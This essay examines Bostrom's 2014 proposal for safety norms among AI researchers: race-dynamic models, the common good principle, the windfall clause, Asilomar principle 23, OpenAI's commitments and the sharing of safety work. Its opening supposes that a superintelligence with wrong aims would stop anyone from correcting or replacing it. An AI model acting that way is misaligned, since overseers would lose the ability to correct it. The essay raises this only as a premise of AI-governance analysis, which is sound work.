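# Bostrom's proposal for safety norms among AI researchers

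## What Bostrom proposed in 2014 and why he started with norms

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, considers what would happen if people built a superintelligence. He defines this as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Its makers would have to ensure that it does what they intend and does not harm them, which Bostrom calls the control problem. He thinks they would probably get only one attempt, because a superintelligence with the wrong aims would stop anyone from replacing or correcting it.

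Most of the book analyses that problem. The last two chapters turn to what people should do about it, and on page 259, almost at the end, Bostrom suggests promoting "best practices" among AI researchers. The suggestion takes up a single paragraph, which has five parts:

1. Researchers should spread whatever they learn about the control problem.
2. Some risky experiments, especially those in which a program repeatedly improves itself, may require capability control, which means limiting what a system is able to do. The aim is to avoid setting off a runaway rise in intelligence by accident.
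3. Practitioners should state a commitment to safety.
4. They should endorse the common good principle, a norm that reserves superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity.
5. They should promise to ramp up safety if superintelligence begins to look more imminent.

In 2014 Bostrom was mostly asking researchers to make statements (the commitment, the endorsement and the promise) rather than to spread results or limit experiments. He wrote that putting safety methods into practice was "not so relevant today" but would become more so as the field advanced, whereas it was "not too soon" to ask for the statements. He conceded that pious words would not make a dangerous technology safe. His text treats the endorsement and the promise as parts of a commitment to safety, but it helps to count them separately, since a researcher could easily make one and refuse the other.

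Bostrom ranks the proposal low among the book's priorities. In chapter 15, he looks for problems that are urgent, worth solving across a wide range of scenarios, and responsive to a little extra effort. Two objectives seem to him to fit best. The first is strategic analysis, the search for considerations that could overturn our view of what to aim at. The second is capacity-building, by which he means recruiting donors and researchers who take the long-run future seriously. He then turns to "particular measures", which he says "could also" offer cost-effective opportunities. Best practices come second among these, after technical safety research and before a loose group of other opportunities that ranges from cognitive enhancement to world politics. *Superintelligence 29*, Katja Grace's (2015) summary for an online reading group on the book, also lists the proposal among other interventions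 that might be cost-effective.

Bostrom never applies his own tests of urgency and tractability to the proposal. His argument for it is in the previous chapter, where he discusses how competition affects safety.

### The race dynamic

Bostrom writes that a race dynamic exists when one project fears that another will overtake it, even if the rival is not real (p. 246). For example, the Allies would probably have built the atomic bomb more slowly had they not wrongly believed that the Germans might be close to building one too. He expects at least a mild race toward superintelligence and thinks a severe one is possible. States might fight over it, but he expects most of the harm to come from teams that spend less on precaution and stop sharing ideas about control because they fear losing.

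The book sketches a model of this, and *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, gives the full version. The report became a journal article of the same name in 2016. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity and ranges from 0, where a team values a rival's success as much as its own, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

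If two equally capable teams with e = 1 both choose a safety level of 0.6, each has an even chance of winning and expects 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. If one team then lowers its safety to 0.59, it wins for certain and expects 0.59, almost twice as much, while its rival expects nothing. The rival does best to answer with 0.58. The undercutting continues until both teams reach zero, where the winner is sure to cause a disaster. If both had stayed at total safety, each would have expected 0.50.

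Suppose nothing changes except that each team now values the other's safe success as much as its own, so that e = 0. If both teams choose a safety level of 0.6, each expects a payoff of 0.60 whoever wins. A team that lowers its safety to 0.59 is certain to win, but its expected payoff falls to 0.59 because it values a safe win by either team equally.

In the model, any enmity above zero gives a team a reason to choose slightly less safety than an evenly matched rival. If both teams choose safety level s, each expects s(1 − e/2), where e is the level of enmity. A team that goes slightly lower expects just under s. At e = 0.1, a team expects 0.57 if both stay at 0.6, but 0.59 if it alone drops to 0.59.

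Goodwill increases safety more when one team is ahead. Armstrong and colleagues show that if the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. A team with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 at full enmity, 0.6 when enmity falls by half, and 1, or total safety, once enmity falls to 0.3.

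The book describes this a little carelessly, treating safety on page 247 only as a penalty on a team's performance. Grace (2015), in *Superintelligence 28*, objected that if precautions only hurt performance, nobody would take them even without competitors. The winner has to gain something from its own precautions, since a destroyed world is worth nothing to it. In many models with that feature, competition leaves less safety than the teams would like, but not necessarily none. Grace is right about the book's description, but the technical report does include this payoff. As the worked example shows, safety still falls to zero when the teams are equally capable, which the book itself calls the worst case.

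Bostrom draws two further lessons on page 248. More teams make a race more dangerous, because each has less chance of coming first and is readier to gamble. And information about the teams' positions is, in expectation, bad. A leader who knows it is ahead can afford more caution, but a laggard who knows it is behind will cut corners to catch up, and in the models the harm outweighs the benefit. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues yield the following chances of disaster at full enmity, when teams draw their capabilities at random from a range twice as wide as the range of safety levels:

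| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Both lessons hold here, but not everywhere, and the book overstates them. "In every scenario, more competitors means more risk," Bostrom writes, but the technical report includes an exception: extra teams lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams take risks in that setting, and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. At full enmity, the report's formula makes five teams safer than two once the capability range passes about 7.3, which is well within the range shown in the book's chart.

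The lesson about information also needs qualifying. In the model, complete ignorance is never worse than the alternatives. But when enmity is low and capability matters little, teams that know everyone's position can be safer than teams that know only their own. For two teams with enmity (e) and the capability range both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% when all positions are public and 78% when each team knows only its own.

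A deeper worry is that the model may not resemble AI development at all. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher whose comments Grace published alongside the summary, doubted that more safety always means less capability. Many researchers may care about safety for its own sake, and customers may reward careful firms. If the field moves toward systems that work closely with people over long periods, a safer system may also be a better one. Precautions would then raise a team's score, so a team that cut them to get ahead would lose the race.

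One participant in the reading group disagreed with Brundage, replying that most of the value of acting lies in the cases where incentives point the wrong way, so favourable incentives in other cases should not shift anyone's focus. That is reasonable advice about where to spend effort, but it is a weak defence of the model. How much effort the bad cases deserve depends on how likely they are, which is what Brundage was disputing.

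Some later evidence suggests that the trade-off between caution and speed is real. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so," and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. If caution made their companies faster, they would have little reason to wait for competitors to pause.

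Brundage thought the model might be most useful for prompting richer ones, and economists have since developed some. They agree with Bostrom about the number of teams. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that a more fragmented industry shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed. Their findings about information complicate his view considerably. In the 2013 model, each team chooses once and cannot react to the others. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms watch each other and can stop permanently at any time. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and the danger eventually outweighs the profit from continuing, the race ends by a definite point. If the news travels slowly, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. But faster news can also backfire when each firm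 is only moderately confident that its rival is rational, because quick detection tempts both to wait for the other to stop first.

So Bostrom's warning about information applies to teams that learn their standing and then decide once how much risk to take. It applies poorly to firms that can see a rival slow down and do the same. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, firms can pause and resume, and mutual restraint becomes harder to sustain if they can hide new capabilities until deployment.

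That second model also sorts races by how dangerous they are. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. When the risk is high, the position reverses. In between, racing and restraint are both stable. The same three zones turn up in a simpler game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), where each of two players develops either always safely or always unsafely. Unsafe play is the only equilibrium while its maximum risk of ruin stays below about 0.52, and safe play is the only one above about 0.92. Between those values either pattern sustains itself. (The experiment's main finding is in its title, and it fits what Bostrom says about laggards.)

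A norm is most likely to work in the middle zone, where restraint and racing are both stable. Much then depends on what each side expects of the other, and a public norm is one easy way to shape those expectations. If undercutting is always advantageous, people would have to act against their own interest to follow a norm against it.

### Why a norm came before a treaty

The obvious remedy for racing is for rivals to join forces, and Bostrom favours this. On page 253 he imagines teams pooling their efforts, firms merging or investing in one another, and states forming a joint international project. But for the present he recommends that people declare a moral norm, the common good principle, rather than take any of these steps. His argument on pages 253 and 254 goes roughly as follows.

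Bostrom argues that collaboration should start as early as possible. As long as nobody knows which project will reach superintelligence first, everyone has a selfish reason to favour sharing the gains. Bostrom calls this uncertainty a veil of ignorance. As projects get closer to superintelligence, the uncertainty fades and a frontrunner can see what it would give up by sharing.

However, a formal worldwide agreement cannot start early. In 2014 too few people took the prospect of superintelligence seriously, and there was no clear path to it. Formal collaboration might even do harm if pooling ideas brings superintelligence closer before anyone has solved the control problem. The best form of collaboration for the time being is therefore one that needs no formal agreement and does not speed up AI. Declaring a norm meets both conditions, and declaring it early gives it time to become entrenched.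 Responsible individuals and organisations would adopt it first. Later a wider group could endorse it and write it into laws and treaties, once someone had turned its vague wording into verifiable requirements.

The veil of ignorance is a reason to agree on something early, but a binding treaty, if available, would serve that purpose better than a norm. The case for starting with a norm therefore depends on the claim that no treaty was available in 2014. Bostrom accepts this limit on the argument, since he expects law to follow.

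The worry that collaboration would speed up AI has weaker support. On page 249, Bostrom lists less haste among the benefits of collaboration. In an endnote, he adds that partners would share ideas about capability as well as control, perhaps with a slight net gain in the research community's collective intelligence. It is unclear from this evidence whether collaboration would hasten or delay superintelligence, and Bostrom hedges on the question.

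A participant in the reading group challenged the proposal's weakest point, predicting that everyone would support the common good principle beforehand but that whoever gained an advantage would then decline to share it. The participant thought the only hope was an early collaboration so intertwined that no party could gain dominance by cheating. This objection uses Bostrom's own remark about frontrunners against his proposal. A norm is easy to accept before anyone knows who will be ahead because it binds people only loosely, and for the same reason it may not restrain anyone once they do know. Bostrom can reply only that the norm would have time to become established.

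In the race model, an established norm could improve safety by reducing enmity between teams. Armstrong and colleagues list agreement on common aims among the ways to do this. Lower enmity lets a leading team spend more of its lead on safety, but it doesn't help when two teams are level unless enmity disappears altogether. If the model is any guide, the norm would help most when the frontrunner has a comfortable lead and sincerely minds less about losing.

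Brundage separately objected that many of Bostrom's proposals in these pages depend on low recalcitrance, which in the book means that a system offers little resistance to efforts to improve it. A secretive international project makes less sense if building advanced AI takes long, incremental work. He also thought "AI" was too coarse a category for planning collaboration, since the urgency depends on what kind of system people are building. Both points weaken the case for the joint project more than the case for the norm, which is about as easy to declare whether progress is fast or slow.

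### Did Bostrom call for heavy regulation?

Some readers thought Bostrom had asked for much more than a norm. The clearest case is Ben Goertzel, who leads an open-source project to build general AI. In the abstract of *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), he says that Bostrom wants heavy regulation of advanced AI, and perhaps its restriction to a small set of government-approved researchers. His main evidence is page 253, where Bostrom says that an international project to build safe superintelligence would have to be an "extremely tightly controlled joint enterprise". Its scientists might have to live in physical isolation, with one carefully vetted channel to the outside world. Bostrom adds a little later that all of humanity, represented by the United Nations General Assembly, could in principle sponsor a project that employs a single scientist. Goertzel thinks Bostrom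 is advocating that the world's governments jointly take control of AI research.

The quotations are real, and the passage is as unsettling as Goertzel finds it. But Bostrom is describing what such a project would require if states attempted one. The words that Goertzel replaces with an ellipsis say that the project would pose "a different order of challenge" from earlier scientific collaborations because of its security implications. Bostrom adds, in a sentence that Goertzel does quote, that the necessary security might be nearly unattainable at present. The lone scientist illustrates a narrower point, that many people can have a say in a project's aims without working on it. (An endnote specifies the scientist: "A PhD student.")

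Goertzel also stops quoting Bostrom too soon. In the next paragraph, Bostrom calls formal worldwide collaboration hard to establish and possibly counterproductive, and in the one after that he proposes the norm. Goertzel partly concedes the problem with his reading when he writes that Bostrom "does not come right out and say" that a small elite should build the technology, "but he almost does."

Part of the complaint still holds once the text is restored. Bostrom does want laws and treaties eventually, and he and Goertzel disagree about secrecy. Bostrom wants AI projects to get better at keeping secrets, and on page 258 he worries that academics, who are used to publishing everything, will find this hard. Goertzel's project publishes its code so that outsiders can examine and improve it, though he admits that people with bad aims could copy it.

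## The common good principle and the windfall clause

Bostrom states the common good principle in a single sentence on page 254: "Superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all of humanity and in ..." He wanted people to adopt it early.

An endnote on page 303 clarifies the common good principle. People should give due weight to the well-being of animals and other sentient beings, including any future digital minds. Developers may not substitute their own moral intuitions for those of the wider moral community. People may still own superintelligences after they are developed, along with the algorithms and data inside them. Bostrom takes no view on which legal or political system would serve such a world best. He asks only that people choose the system by the principle's standard, and not to suit the first developers, to the extent that the way superintelligence is first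 developed determines that choice.

The endnote changes what a signatory agrees to. Few readers would guess that "all of humanity" includes pigs or conscious programs, so someone could sincerely endorse the sentence but reject the note. The remark about property makes the principle easier for a company to accept, because it leaves open who may own a superintelligence.

### Why share the gains?

Bostrom gives his reasons for sharing on pages 249 to 251. His moral argument is that anyone who builds a superintelligence endangers everybody on the planet, including people who never agreed to it. Fairness requires at least that those who bear a risk get a share of whatever it yields, so everybody should get a share. Bostrom notes that this argument doesn't depend on a belief in equality. Someone who is untroubled by great fortunes can still object to a person who gambles with other people's lives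 and keeps all the winnings. However, the argument leaves the size of the share open, and a token payment would arguably satisfy it.

He adds two appeals to self-interest. One is that sharing weakens the race. If everybody benefits equally from any project's success, there is less reason to fight over who succeeds, and a project that can prove its generosity should attract more supporters and fewer enemies. (In the race model, this amounts to lower enmity.)

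The other appeal rests on how much there would be to share. If the observable universe is as empty as it looks, it contains more than one vacant galaxy for each person alive. Bostrom thinks most people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies. The expected number of galaxies is the same, but a second galaxy would add very little to an ordinary life. Self-interested people should therefore favour a deal that guarantees everyone a share.

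Bostrom admits that some people don't think this way. To a utilitarian, a billion galaxies are worth a billion times as much as one, because they can hold a billion times as many happy lives. Other people care about rank, and if several of them want to be the richest person alive, no prize is large enough to satisfy them all.

These cases matter because the principle has to persuade developers, and a leading developer's chance of winning is far better than one in a billion. Suppose the prize is 8.3 billion galaxies, one for each person, and the owner of a project has a 10% chance of taking all of them. An owner who would be content with one galaxy still does best to share. An owner whose wants have no limit compares one galaxy from sharing with an expected 830 million from not sharing. A utilitarian owner would mind sharing less if the other recipients also filled their galaxies with happy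 lives. The argument is therefore more persuasive to people with ordinary wants than to the very ambitious, who may be overrepresented among AI developers.

Great wealth buys little extra life today, but Bostrom also acknowledges that digital minds could spend it on longer lives or greater mental capacity, so greed would make more sense. He argues, however, that physics limits how far anyone can convert resources into a longer life. He also thinks most people would take 2,000 extra years for certain over a one-in-ten chance of 30,000, although the gamble is worth 3,000 years on average. He concludes that the prudential case depends on the person and the situation, but that on the whole people are more likely to get what they want if the gains are widely spread.

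### The windfall clause

A company can commit itself to the principle by adopting what Bostrom calls a windfall clause, a promise made in advance that profits up to some very high threshold will go to shareholders as usual and everything above it will go to humanity, either evenly or by some other universal moral standard. His example threshold is $1 trillion a year. A firm that made $1.4 trillion in a year would share $400 billion, or about $48 a person if split evenly among the world's 8.3 billion people. A firm that made $10 trillion would share $9 trillion, or about $1,084 a person.

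Bostrom thinks the promise should cost a firm almost nothing, since any given firm is extremely unlikely to earn so much and managers usually ignore possibilities that remote. States could make a similar promise about any national output above, say, 90% of the world's total.

As Bostrom first states the clause, a firm that has reached the threshold keeps none of any further profit, so it has no financial reason to earn more and a strong reason to hide what it earns. He suggests in an endnote that the firm might keep more than an equal share of the excess.

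This part of the proposal has a documented line of descent. The EA Forum's *Windfall Clause*, a reference entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, credits Bostrom with the idea and the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of his Oxford institute, with developing it. The main result was a report by O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), *The Windfall Clause*, which OpenAI helped to fund. They propose a binding contract and tie payments to a firm's profits as a share of world output, so that the thresholds rise with the economy. Their illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets:

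| Profits as a share of world output | Share of profits in this bracket that the firm gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

"The Windfall Clause" gives the example of a firm that makes $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. Under the paper's schedule, the firm would owe $488 billion, a little under 10% of its profits. Under Bostrom's original proposal, it would owe everything above $1 trillion, or $4 trillion. Divided among today's population, that is about $59 a person under the newer schedule and $482 under the original. The newer schedule ensures that the firm always gains by earning more, but the public gives up most of the windfall it would receive under Bostrom's proposal.

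O'Keefe and colleagues also ask whether American company directors, who owe duties to shareholders, could legally sign the clause. They argue that courts should judge it by its expected cost at the time of signing, much as they would judge stock options. Mark Zuckerberg's 2005 options in Facebook eventually yielded over $5.3 billion, but that doesn't mean they were excessive when the company granted them.

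*The Windfall Clause* estimates the cost by assuming a 1% chance that a firm will owe $488 billion every year from 2060 onwards. Discounted at 10% a year, this comes to $649 million today, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. The paper discounts by multiplying by 0.9 for each year of delay. The more usual method, dividing by 1.1, gives about $1.1 billion.

The 1% probability affects the expected cost more than the discounting does. A firm with a 10% chance of such profits would face ten times the cost. O'Keefe and colleagues call the project time-sensitive for this reason, since a firm becomes less likely to sign once it has a clear prospect of a windfall. They hope that goodwill, easier recruitment and a lower risk of expropriation will persuade firms before then. But they also describe signing as a "costly signal" of good intentions, which is hard to reconcile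 with their legal argument. If the promise is cheap enough for directors to make without harming shareholders, outsiders can infer little from it about how the firm will behave when payment is due.

*The Windfall Clause* has decent answers to some other objections. To stop a firm from moving its profits to a subsidiary, the contract could bind the parent company and count the whole group's earnings. If investors prefer firms that haven't signed, a signatory could promise shares instead of cash, which would leave it freer to raise new money. Taxes would be more legitimate than the clause and harder to avoid, but a national tax mainly benefits that nation's citizens, and the report considers a global tax politically out of reach for now.

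Enforcing the clause is harder, because a firm that owed these sums would be among the most powerful organisations in the world and might defeat, bribe or threaten whoever tried to collect. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing courts with wide reach and giving the recipients access to any AI that would help the firm in litigation, but they admit that they cannot guarantee the rule of law. They are also "not very confident" that firms should adopt the clause, and present it as an idea worth investigating.

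### The Asilomar principles

The common good principle reappears, nearly word for word, in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). The institute is a think tank concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, and the 23 principles came out of a conference it held for leaders from universities and industry. Under Principle 23, headed "Common Good", superintelligence should be developed only in "the service of widely shared ethical ideals" and for "the benefit of all ...".

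The Asilomar version reverses the order of Bostrom's two conditions. It also adds closing words that more plainly rule out the outcome he worries about in the endnote, where the first developer takes everything. It does not cover animals or digital minds. Asilomar principle 22 requires strict controls on recursively self-improving systems, which is similar to Bostrom's advice about risky experiments.

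The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers drafted the list. They condensed views from existing reports into a set of principles, which they revised heavily after surveying the participants. At the conference, small groups proposed changes, new principles and sometimes several competing versions of the same one. The organisers then surveyed all the participants on each version and kept only the principles that at least 90% supported.

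That account does not name Bostrom, so the case that the principle derives from his proposal rests on the similarity between the two texts. Both use the heading "common good", apply only to superintelligence, and contain the words "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals". The drafters are very unlikely to have arrived at all three independently.

The 90% threshold shows that nearly everyone present found the wording acceptable. Broad acceptance helps a norm spread, but people can easily agree on a sentence that leaves the difficult choices open. The California Legislature's *CA ACR96*, a resolution introduced in the 2023–24 session, later recited the principle along with others on the list. Such resolutions express an opinion and impose no duties on developers, so this falls well short of the verifiable requirements Bostrom hoped for.

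### OpenAI's promises

OpenAI is a harder case, because it made promises like these and then became one of the leading developers. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, still says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". This is weaker than Bostrom's principle, because it lacks the word "only" and doesn't mention shared ethical ideals.

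In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said its main duty was to humanity and promised to avoid uses of AGI that would unduly concentrate power. It also promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and assist it, typically once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This addresses the race more directly than any other promise discussed here. But OpenAI decides whether a rival's values and safety are good enough, so it could keep competing for years without clearly breaking this promise.

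In 2019 OpenAI also adopted a profit cap, which O'Keefe and colleagues cite as a precedent for the windfall clause. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI's non-profit would receive the rest. If a $10 million investment grew to $10 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the non-profit $9 billion.

OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The non-profit foundation kept control and received about 26% of the shares, plus rights to more if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. This stake is valuable even if OpenAI is only moderately successful. But if OpenAI is enormously successful, which is the case a windfall clause is meant for, investors now keep returns that the cap would have passed to the foundation.

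O'Keefe and colleagues had warned that windfall promises become more expensive to make as a windfall becomes more likely. What happened to the cap fits both that warning and another of their worries equally well, that investors will favour companies without such limits.

At the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held OpenAI shares worth $140.2 billion and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Together that is about $20 for every person on Earth. The foundation's grants that year came to about $41 million, or 0.025% of those holdings. In the most recent eight months of 2026, it approved $1 billion in grants and has paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the same tax filing.

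Control of OpenAI matters as much as its money, and a stock market listing may soon test the promise more severely. In June 2026 the company filed preliminary paperwork to sell shares to the public, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). Bracy (2026), a critic of the restructuring, points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that a special class of share lets the foundation control the board even if it sells its 26% stake. This protects the mission from outside shareholders, but it also means the people in control need not have any of the foundation's money at risk. Chief executive Sam Altman says the mission will come before the share price, and told an interviewer that if the price drops, "then it falls" (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price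 will come second*).

### Who speaks for humanity?

The most obvious complaint about the principle is that it is vague. OpenAI's directors, for example, can claim to serve all of humanity under either structure. Bostrom concedes the vagueness, and expected verifiable requirements to follow. The windfall clause is one such requirement, but it covers only money. Nobody has produced one for "widely shared ethical ideals", and it is hard to see what an inspector would check.

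In *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, his review of the book, Brundage writes that the principle is worth instilling in AI researchers. But he says it isn't obvious how much progress it represents, because people have long recognised the social stakes of research and called for building values into technology. He also finds few concrete proposals in these chapters. For example, Bostrom recommends that AI companies invest in one another but doesn't explain how to bring this about in a competitive market.

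Brundage is right about the general sentiment, but the older calls he mentions are for responsible innovation as a whole, while Bostrom worries that a single winner could keep nearly everything. The windfall clause specifically addresses that problem, and Brundage's review does not discuss it.

It is also unclear who decides what benefits humanity. In an endnote, Bostrom forbids developers to rely on their own moral intuitions, but he doesn't say who should decide instead. He says the principle is compatible with "coherent extrapolated volition", the idea that a superintelligence should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more carefully. That leaves the question to the machine, but somebody still has to decide to build it that way. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* raises the same problem for the later list, arguing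 that unless developers disclose what their systems are for, the public has to trust "technology elites" to resolve the ambiguities reasonably.

O'Keefe and colleagues mention several options for governing a windfall fund: electing its managers, giving international organisations a role, and giving individuals the right to challenge its decisions in court. They deliberately leave aside who should control the AI. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) look for policies that people with many different values would have more reason to support if superintelligence were coming. This may show where agreement is possible, but they don't pick an authority to decide when people disagree.

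The most serious objection is that a share of the gains doesn't make up for a lack of consent. Bostrom argues that fairness entitles people to a share because AI development endangers their lives without their agreement. But playing Russian roulette with someone else's head would be unacceptable even if you promised them half the prize money. Bostrom can fairly reply that he called sharing a minimal requirement and never said it was enough. In that case, though, a developer could fully satisfy the common good principle and still have no right to proceed.

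The Future of Life Institute has since addressed this directly in its 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which has more than 106,000 signatures and calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The institute summarises the two conditions for lifting the prohibition as broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Principle 23 would let a well-meaning developer go ahead against the public's wishes, which the statement would not allow. But even strong public support is less than everyone's consent, and neither condition guarantees anyone a share of the gains. A person could consistently support both the principle and the statement, since they concern different questions.

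### From a pledge to shares

Bostrom's own later proposal relies on share ownership. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) suggests that one or more companies develop AGI under government rules while people and governments around the world buy their shares. In one version, no country could hold more than about 20%. He argues that property law is better tested than any institution designed for AGI, that powerful shareholders would have reason to defend the arrangement, and that rival states could invest in the leading project instead of racing against it.

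He defends the fairness of this model with the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to nearly 1, where one person has everything. If the United States nationalised AGI and all its citizens shared it equally, 4.2% of the world's people would own all of it, and the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for share ownership worldwide is 0.90 to 0.92, so open investment would be slightly less unequal if people bought AGI shares in the same pattern as other shares. An even payout to everyone, as in the original windfall clause, would have a coefficient of 0.

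Bostrom answers the complaint that poor people could buy hardly any shares by asking, "compared to what?" They would probably have even less influence over a national project or a privately held company, and governments or charities could buy shares for them. This is a good answer to someone who favours nationalisation, but it is less convincing given his own earlier proposal, since the same companies could also adopt a windfall clause. However, a generous clause would reduce what investors stand to gain, and the model relies on their stake in its success.

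The paper also returns to the galaxies. If one slightly generous person ended up with 1,000 of them and gave away 0.1%, everyone alive could have about 10 solar systems. Bostrom now gives several reasons to doubt that this makes advance arrangements unnecessary. The resources may not be available, generous people may change, and many people want to be ahead of others. Such a distant prospect may also do little to calm a government that fears losing the race, whereas it can already hold shares. In 2014 Bostrom treated the desire for rank as an exception to his argument, but here it is one of his reasons for wanting a more tangible stake.

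In a preamble to a later version, Bostrom describes the model as "basically the status quo" and says he doesn't hold it with very high conviction. Others want a bigger change from current practice. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a joint project with a monopoly on AGI, based largely on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that ran communications satellites. One aim is to make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. Bostrom objects that those who now hold power may have little reason to accept more inclusive schemes, and that agreement could take too long. He made a similar point about formal worldwide collaboration in 2014, when he proposed the norm.

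## Shared safety practices and the promise to do more later

In his paragraph on best practices, Bostrom proposes the common good principle and also asks AI researchers to share what they learn about the control problem, restrict risky experiments, commit to safety in general, and promise to do more if superintelligence begins to look close.

These requests differ mainly in how easily anyone can tell whether a laboratory has complied. A laboratory has clearly not complied if it keeps a useful safety method to itself or lets a self-improving program run without limits. A general pledge of safety is much harder to break, because a laboratory can cite almost any precaution as proof of commitment. The promise to do more later is conditional, so outsiders can check it only if it specifies both the condition and what the laboratory will do when that condition is met.

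### Overpopulation on Mars

Many AI researchers thought the subject was premature. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known version of this objection in an interview that *Superintelligence 29* reproduces. He compared work on preventing AI from turning evil to "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said the problem might become real in hundreds or thousands of years, but he didn't know how to work on it productively now.

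Ng's view is a reason to delay safety research, but not to refuse a promise that takes effect only when the danger is no longer remote. If he is right, that will not happen in his lifetime and he will never have to act on the promise. If he is wrong, he would presumably want to change course anyway. People can therefore make the same promise whether they expect superintelligence in ten years or a thousand.

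A participant in the reading group pointed out that an overcrowded Mars would be easy to notice, but the point at which safety research becomes feasible might not be obvious, and might come too late. The participant suggested that sceptics define a turning point in their position, such as an AI passing some test of humanlike performance, or a measure of expert opinion putting human-level AI a set number of years away.

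Bostrom's version has no such turning point. He asks for more safety when superintelligence "begins to look more imminent", but he doesn't say to whom it must look imminent, how much more safety he wants, or who decides. Two laboratories that sign could both claim to have kept the promise, even if one expects superintelligence in five years and expands its safety team from two people to four, while the other expects it in 50 years and does nothing.

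Bostrom himself gives a reason why leaving the decision to the signatory is risky. On page 258 he imagines a project that has spent years and millions of dollars on a prototype, then learns that a completely different approach would be a bit safer. He hopes the project would abandon its design but fears it would respond with "motivated skepticism". A laboratory judging whether its own products bring superintelligence closer faces the same temptation.

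Relying on the promise also assumes that safety work can wait. If a control method takes ten years to develop and the warning comes five years before superintelligence, everyone can keep the promise and still be unprepared. Bostrom argues on page 231 that superintelligence would be safer if it came later, partly because researchers would have more time to work on control. He can ask worried people for research now and everyone else for a promise without contradicting himself, but the promise is a poor substitute for the research.

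### Sharing safety work without speeding up AI

Just before his request to share progress on control, Bostrom warns that some of this work would also make AI more capable, and that anything that hastens superintelligence "could easily be a net negative" (p. 259). Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a good example. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Researchers developed the method partly to make AI follow human intentions, but it also helped turn language models into products that millions of people wanted.

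Bostrom's 2017 article *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* treats the problem more fully. He writes that sharing safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", as long as it doesn't lead to too much openness of other kinds. He is much less sure about sharing code and scientific ideas, because that helps competitors catch up. His example is a control method that needs six months of extra work after the rest of the AI is finished. A developer with a year's lead could do that work and still be ahead. If everyone has the same algorithms, the leader may be only weeks ahead, and a pause would let a less careful developer overtake it.

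Bostrom also argues for inviting outsiders to help with safety in particular. A developer soon finds out if its AI is less capable than expected, but gets less objective feedback about whether the AI is safe. Developers can therefore deceive themselves more easily about safety, so outside criticism should improve safety work more than capability work.

This distinction is missing from the research culture principle in the Asilomar list, which calls for "cooperation, trust, and transparency" among AI researchers and developers. Conn (2017), in *Research Culture Principle*, supports the principle by observing that even competitors find it useful to share best practices on safety. This is a good reason to share safety practices, but the principle applies to all AI work, so it also covers the kind of openness that worries Bostrom.

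The Frontier Model Forum is a closer match. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry body in July 2023 to develop and share safety practices, and Amazon and Meta later joined. In 2025 its members agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. One company can warn another about a way around its safeguards without publishing code. By Bostrom's reasoning, though, the arrangement has drawbacks. A company that learns about a rival's capabilities also learns where it stands in the race, and outsiders cannot criticise what members tell one another in private.

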